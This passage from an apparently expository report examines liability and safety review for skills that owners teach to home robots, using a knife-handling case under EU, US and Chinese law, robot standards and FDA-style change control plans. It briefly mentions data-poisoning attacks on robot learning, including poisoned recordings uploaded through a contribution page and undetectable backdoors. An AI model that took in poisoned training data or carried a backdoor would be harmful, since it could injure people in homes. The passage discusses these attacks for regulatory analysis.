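| Teacher who shares for free | Probably outside it | Charging a price or sharing revenue |
| Household that installed the skill | Not among the liable parties | Nothing in the Directive; national law on carelessness may apply |
| Independent store | Liable if it can't name its supplier or a responsible company in the EU within a month of a request | Putting its own name on the skill as its maker |
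| Reviewer | Not among the liable parties | Releasing its own version of the skill |
| Robot maker | Liable for the robot, and for skills added within its control | Proving one of the Directive's defences |

If the maker is outside the EU, as Unitree and 1X are, the visitor can also claim from the importer. The store's position is less certain when an unpaid householder supplied the skill, because she may not count as a supplier the store has to name. A store that only connects buyers and sellers has further protection, because it is liable only if an average consumer would think that the store, or someone under its authority, supplied the product.

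The reviewer's position changes if she retrains the skill and releases her own version, because she has then developed software and may legally become its manufacturer. If she only tests the original file and writes a report, the visitor would have to rely on national law or a contract to hold her liable. In a 2017 case about faulty breast implants, the EU's highest court similarly left the liability of the body that had certified the maker largely to national law.

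Makers have legal defences, but these work poorly for connected robots. *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, a summary chart, explains that a maker can usually escape liability for a defect that arose after sale, but not if software or an update within its control caused it. A maker can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The maker might cite the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that some backdoors are undetectable. The visitor could reply that the defect was the missing speed limit, which anyone could have discovered.

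She would also get help proving her claim. A court can order the maker to disclose the evidence it has, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that one was likely. The recitals list machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty. Under the recitals, a court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective, so one successful claim could expose the maker to claims over the whole fleet.

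### When a lesson makes a different machine

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires a maker, before selling a machine, to assess the risks, meet a list of safety requirements and declare that it has done so. It applies from 20 January 2027.

A home robot may not count as machinery. The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them, and a Wi-Fi-connected humanoid that folds laundry could fit that description. The definition of machinery also requires parts joined "for a specific application", while a general-purpose robot has no single application. A machine still counts if it lacks only the software for an application that its maker foresaw. That wording suits a robot sold with no skills installed, but the maker may not have foreseen that someone would teach it to use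 knives.

If the robot is machinery, a lesson could count as a "substantial modification" under the Machinery Regulation, but only if it meets all of the several conditions the regulation sets. Whoever made the modification would then have to take on a manufacturer's duties.

| Condition | Does the knife lesson meet it? |
|---|---|
| Somebody changes the machine physically or digitally after sale | Yes |
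| The maker did not foresee or plan the change | Doubtful, if the maker invites owners to teach |
| The change creates a hazard or increases a risk | Yes, if the robot didn't handle blades before |
| The change requires a new guard or protective device that alters the safety control system, or new measures for stability or strength | Only if the existing limits can't cope with blades |

Because of the last condition, many dangerous lessons do not count as substantial modifications. An owner who teaches a robot to leave knives on the counter within a child's reach increases the risk, but no guard on the robot would reduce it.

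The Regulation also exempts a non-professional user who substantially modifies her own machine for her own use. This lets a family teach its robot without becoming a manufacturer, which seems right. If the teacher publishes the lesson, she no longer acts only for her own use, yet she never touches the robot in Lisbon. The household there changes its robot for its own use, so the exemption probably covers it. The exemption would not cover a care company that installed the skill for its clients. The text was written for someone who alters a machine in front of them, and it doesn't specify who has made the change when one person teaches a skill and another installs it.

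The definition also affects the visitor's claim, because the Product Liability Directive takes its test for a substantial modification from product safety law. For machinery, that is the narrow test in the table. For an ordinary consumer product, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation applies a broader test with no reference to guards, but exempts changes that consumers make for themselves. The same lesson could therefore count as a substantial modification of one kind of robot but not of another. If a modification is substantial, even one due to an AI system's continuous learning, the Directive treats the changed robot as newly supplied on the day of the change.

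### Safety functions that keep learning

Makers of most machines check their own compliance. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six higher-risk categories that need an outside assessment. Two of them cover "self-evolving" systems that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, as separate components or built into a machine. A notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated for the work, must examine the design, verify the individual machine, or approve the maker's whole quality system.

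This requirement probably wouldn't cover the knife skill. A safety function reduces a risk to people, such as by stopping the arm when a child approaches. Putting a knife in a drawer is a task rather than a safety function, even if a mistake could injure someone. The outside assessment also covers only the learning safety system, so the notified body would examine a program that learns to detect children but not the policy that moves the knife. The law doesn't require anyone to certify the knife skill. A private laboratory may certify it, but its certificate creates no legal presumption that the robot is safe.

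The Regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving", and it is unclear what counts. A child detector that keeps adjusting itself in the home surely does. If the maker trains the detector once, freezes it and replaces it every month with a version trained on new recordings, it might not count on a strict reading, because no single version evolves.

Several of the safety requirements bear on user lessons even without an outside assessment:

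- Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings or rules, including during learning, where this could create a hazard.
- A self-evolving machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Nothing that the machine holds may fall, including when the power or the network fails.
- The machine must record changes to its software, and keep a log of the safety software versions uploaded to it for five years.

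The ban on changing safety rules supports limits that no lesson can alter. The requirement to stay within a defined task is harder to apply, because teaching is meant to add tasks. A maker could define the task as "household work" and make the rule almost meaningless, or define it so narrowly that teaching becomes impossible.

The version log would help the visitor find out what the robot was running, but under the Regulation, makers keep it only to show compliance when an authority asks. The Product Liability Directive allows courts to order disclosure, and a court may have to decide how the two rules interact.

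### The postponed duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including some that control the safety of products. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the EU adopted in July, postponed those duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 and moved machinery to a different part of the Act. Only a few of the Act's articles still apply directly to products in that part, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that a machinery maker should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

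The Digital Omnibus requires the European Commission to add duties equivalent to the AI Act's to the Machinery Regulation, also by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements on training data, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. One of those requirements concerns data poisoning, so EU law may eventually require some robot makers to guard against the kind of attack that disabled a robot arm with three recordings.

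A user's lesson would usually fall outside these duties. Under the Omnibus, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intended it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that serve only automation or convenience are excluded, and most of what owners would teach serves only those purposes. A lesson that changed how the robot detects people could fall under the duties.

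If a home robot is classed as a household appliance instead of machinery, the AI Act could apply to it directly from August 2028, because the Act still lists the EU's radio equipment rules among those it works alongside. This depends on whether the robot's AI counts as a safety component and whether the robot needs an outside assessment. A design already on sale by then stays exempt until it changes significantly. It isn't clear from the text whether retraining a shared model on new lessons counts as such a change.

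### Security flaws and updates

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most products that connect to a network, including software sold separately. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited security flaws and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. Their main duties begin on 11 December 2027, when they will also have to fix security flaws throughout a support period, normally of at least five years, and provide free security updates.

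Those duties would cover a flaw like the one that let nearby attackers take control of Unitree's robots. But if the knife owner teaches a dangerous swing in good faith, nobody has exploited a security flaw, so the maker has nothing to report under this Act. If an attacker deliberately uploads poisoned recordings through an open contribution page, the maker might have to report it, depending on whether accepting the recordings was a weakness in the product. A lawyer could argue that it wasn't, because the page worked as designed.

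The Act places duties on people who supply products commercially, so a householder who shares a skill for free normally has no duties under it. The company whose robots run the skill must still protect those robots against tampering.

### The United States and China

In the United States, the visitor's claim would depend mainly on state law. Businesses that sell defective products are generally liable without proof of negligence, while an unpaid teacher would usually be liable only if negligent. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The maker is again easier to sue, because it sold the physical robot and the visitor can argue that the robot's design allowed the cut.

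No US regulator has to approve an ordinary household robot before sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a recall, and companies must report products that could create a substantial hazard. These duties fall on makers, importers and sellers. A person who uploads a free lesson doesn't fit easily into any of these groups.

Under China's Civil Code, an injured person can claim compensation from a product's manufacturer or seller. If a defect is found after sale, both must take remedial steps such as warnings or recalls. These rules would cover the robot, but the Code has no rule specifically about a skill that another customer taught.

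In 2026 China also adopted a standards framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI, which covers complete machines, components, applications, and safety and ethics. Such a framework is mainly a plan for which standards to write. Under Chinese law, national standards marked GB are compulsory and those marked GB/T are recommended, so a humanoid standard binds every maker only if it is marked GB or another law requires it. China could introduce checks faster than the EU, because the state already runs many of the centres where people record demonstrations and could require checks there first.

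### What robot standards certify

Standards turn general duties such as "design a safe machine" into tests. In the EU, a maker that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised, can presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that until harmonised standards appear, makers must still assess risks against current technical standards and keep up with the state of science and technology.

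The main robot standards cover machines or whole installations.

| Standard | What it covers | How it bears on a taught skill |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots, and the workplaces and applications built around them | Assesses the robot together with its tool and task |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, such as mobile servants and devices that help people move | Assesses the robot for its intended use |
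| ISO 25785-1 (a project) | Industrial mobile robots that must keep their balance actively | Concerned with the machine, especially falls |
| UL 3300 | Service, education and entertainment robots for homes and businesses | Assesses the robot as a product |

None of the four standards provides for certifying a skill apart from a machine. ISO publishes three of them but doesn't certify anything. Certification companies test products against its standards.

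ISO 10218 comes closest. Its second part covers the application, so an arm that is safe when moving boxes needs a new assessment if it is given a knife. In a factory, the company that installs the robot, called the integrator, makes this assessment for each application. A home has no integrator, and a family installing a skill is in no position to make the assessment itself.

A good reason not to certify a skill alone is that the same knife skill could be safe on a weak arm that detects people well and dangerous on a strong arm that doesn't. A useful standard would specify what a skill must declare, which limits the robot must enforce, and how to test the two together. A laboratory could then certify version 4 of the skill for a named robot, as in the approval on the knife skill's test list.

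### Approving a range of changes in advance

Even a certificate of that kind would expire at the next update. For medical devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles this with predetermined change control plans. A maker describes future changes when it first applies for permission to sell a device, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) says this particularly suits devices designed to change over time.

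According to the National Law Review, the FDA issued its first guidance on 4 December 2024 and the current version on 18 August 2025. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current version, recommends that a plan have three parts, which would apply to the knife skill as follows.

| Part of the plan | Possible content for the knife skill |
|---|---|
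| The planned changes | New handle shapes, knives up to 400 g, drawers below waist height |
| How the maker will develop, test and release them | Only screened recordings; replay of the original trials; 60 new real trials without a drop; release to 100 homes first |
| The likely effect of the changes | Whether they could speed up the blade, weaken the stop for children or affect other skills |

Anything outside the plan, such as a 700 g cleaver or handing a knife to a person, would need a new review.

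The case for using such plans with robots is mostly practical. No store would pay to repeat the full tests after every weekly update, so without a plan, a maker has a reason to ignore the rule or stop improving the robot. A plan would also require the maker to write down its tests before it knows the results, and to tell teachers in advance which lessons it can accept quickly.

The Machinery Regulation already includes part of this idea. A change that the maker foresaw or planned is not a substantial modification, and the maker's risk assessment must cover how a machine that learns is intended to evolve. But unless an outside assessment is compulsory, nobody else checks the plan, so a maker could approve its own plan for almost any change.

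The comparison with medical devices has serious limits. An AI program that looks for tumours in scans has a narrow purpose and one company controlling its changes, whereas a shared robot model has thousands of purposes and learns from strangers. The maker can't describe in advance what those strangers will teach it, and a poisoned recording could pass every test in the plan.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a plan permits any update that raises the failure rate by no more than a tenth. Ten such updates in a row could multiply the rate by 1.1<sup>10</sup>, or about 2.6, although each one followed the plan. The maker should therefore compare every update with the version that the reviewer approved, as well as with the previous version.

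Plans look most useful for changes within a single skill, such as new handles and new drawers. They are less suitable for a whole shared model, because "the robot will learn more tasks" is too vague to approve. There is also no regulator with the authority to approve plans for household robots, as the FDA can for medical devices.

### Should review be compulsory?

People who want compulsory review can point to the visitor in Lisbon, who had no chance to read the skill's ratings or refuse to install it. She might get compensation under liability law, but only after the injury, and only if she can find someone able to pay. A compulsory check would also give her a named reviewer and a record of what that reviewer tested. Voluntary review tends to attract careful developers, so the skills that most need checking may never reach a laboratory.

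Opponents have several good replies. Reviews cost money and take time, and delaying a version that fixes a fault can lead to injuries. Review also favours large makers, which can afford a compliance department, over people like a retired carer with a useful lesson. It may create false confidence, because a pass can prove so little. There is also little public evidence yet of injuries from shared robot skills, so legislators would be regulating a harm whose size nobody has measured.

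The disagreement depends heavily on how many homes a skill reaches. To illustrate the effect of scale with invented figures, suppose an unreviewed knife skill cuts someone once in a million uses, each home uses it once a day, and a $3,000 review prevents a third of the cuts.

| Homes using the skill | Expected cuts a year without review | Cuts prevented in a year | Cost for each cut prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
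| 10,000 | 3.65 | 1.2 | About $2,500 |
| 20 | 0.0073 | 0.0024 | About $1.2 million |

Requiring the same laboratory test in both cases would protect people at little cost in the first, but would probably make the skill unavailable in the second. The people in the 20 homes might work with one hand and have no alternative. But a visitor to one of those homes faces the same risk at each use as a visitor anywhere else, and it would be unfair to leave her unprotected because few people use the skill.

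The duty could therefore depend on both danger and reach. A towel-folding skill would need only an automatic scan and the robot's fixed limits. A skill that handles blades, hot liquids or medicines, or lifts people, would need a basic safety check by someone other than its teacher before any other home could install it. It would need the full set of trials before more than, say, 500 homes could install it. Skill authors might split one skill into several near-identical packages to stay under that limit, so the store would have to count these together.

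Stores or makers should pay for the basic check, because they profit from having many skills. The Machinery Regulation already requires notified bodies to consider the needs of small and medium-sized companies when they set fees. A similar rule for skills should also cover individuals. Urgent repairs could go out before the full review if they only make the robot slower or more restricted, but a maker who uses that exception to release a new feature should lose the right to use it again.

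Even if review were compulsory, someone would still have to write the tests, and makers know the most about their robots. They should contribute evidence but not have the final vote on which of their own skills are dangerous enough to need an outside check.
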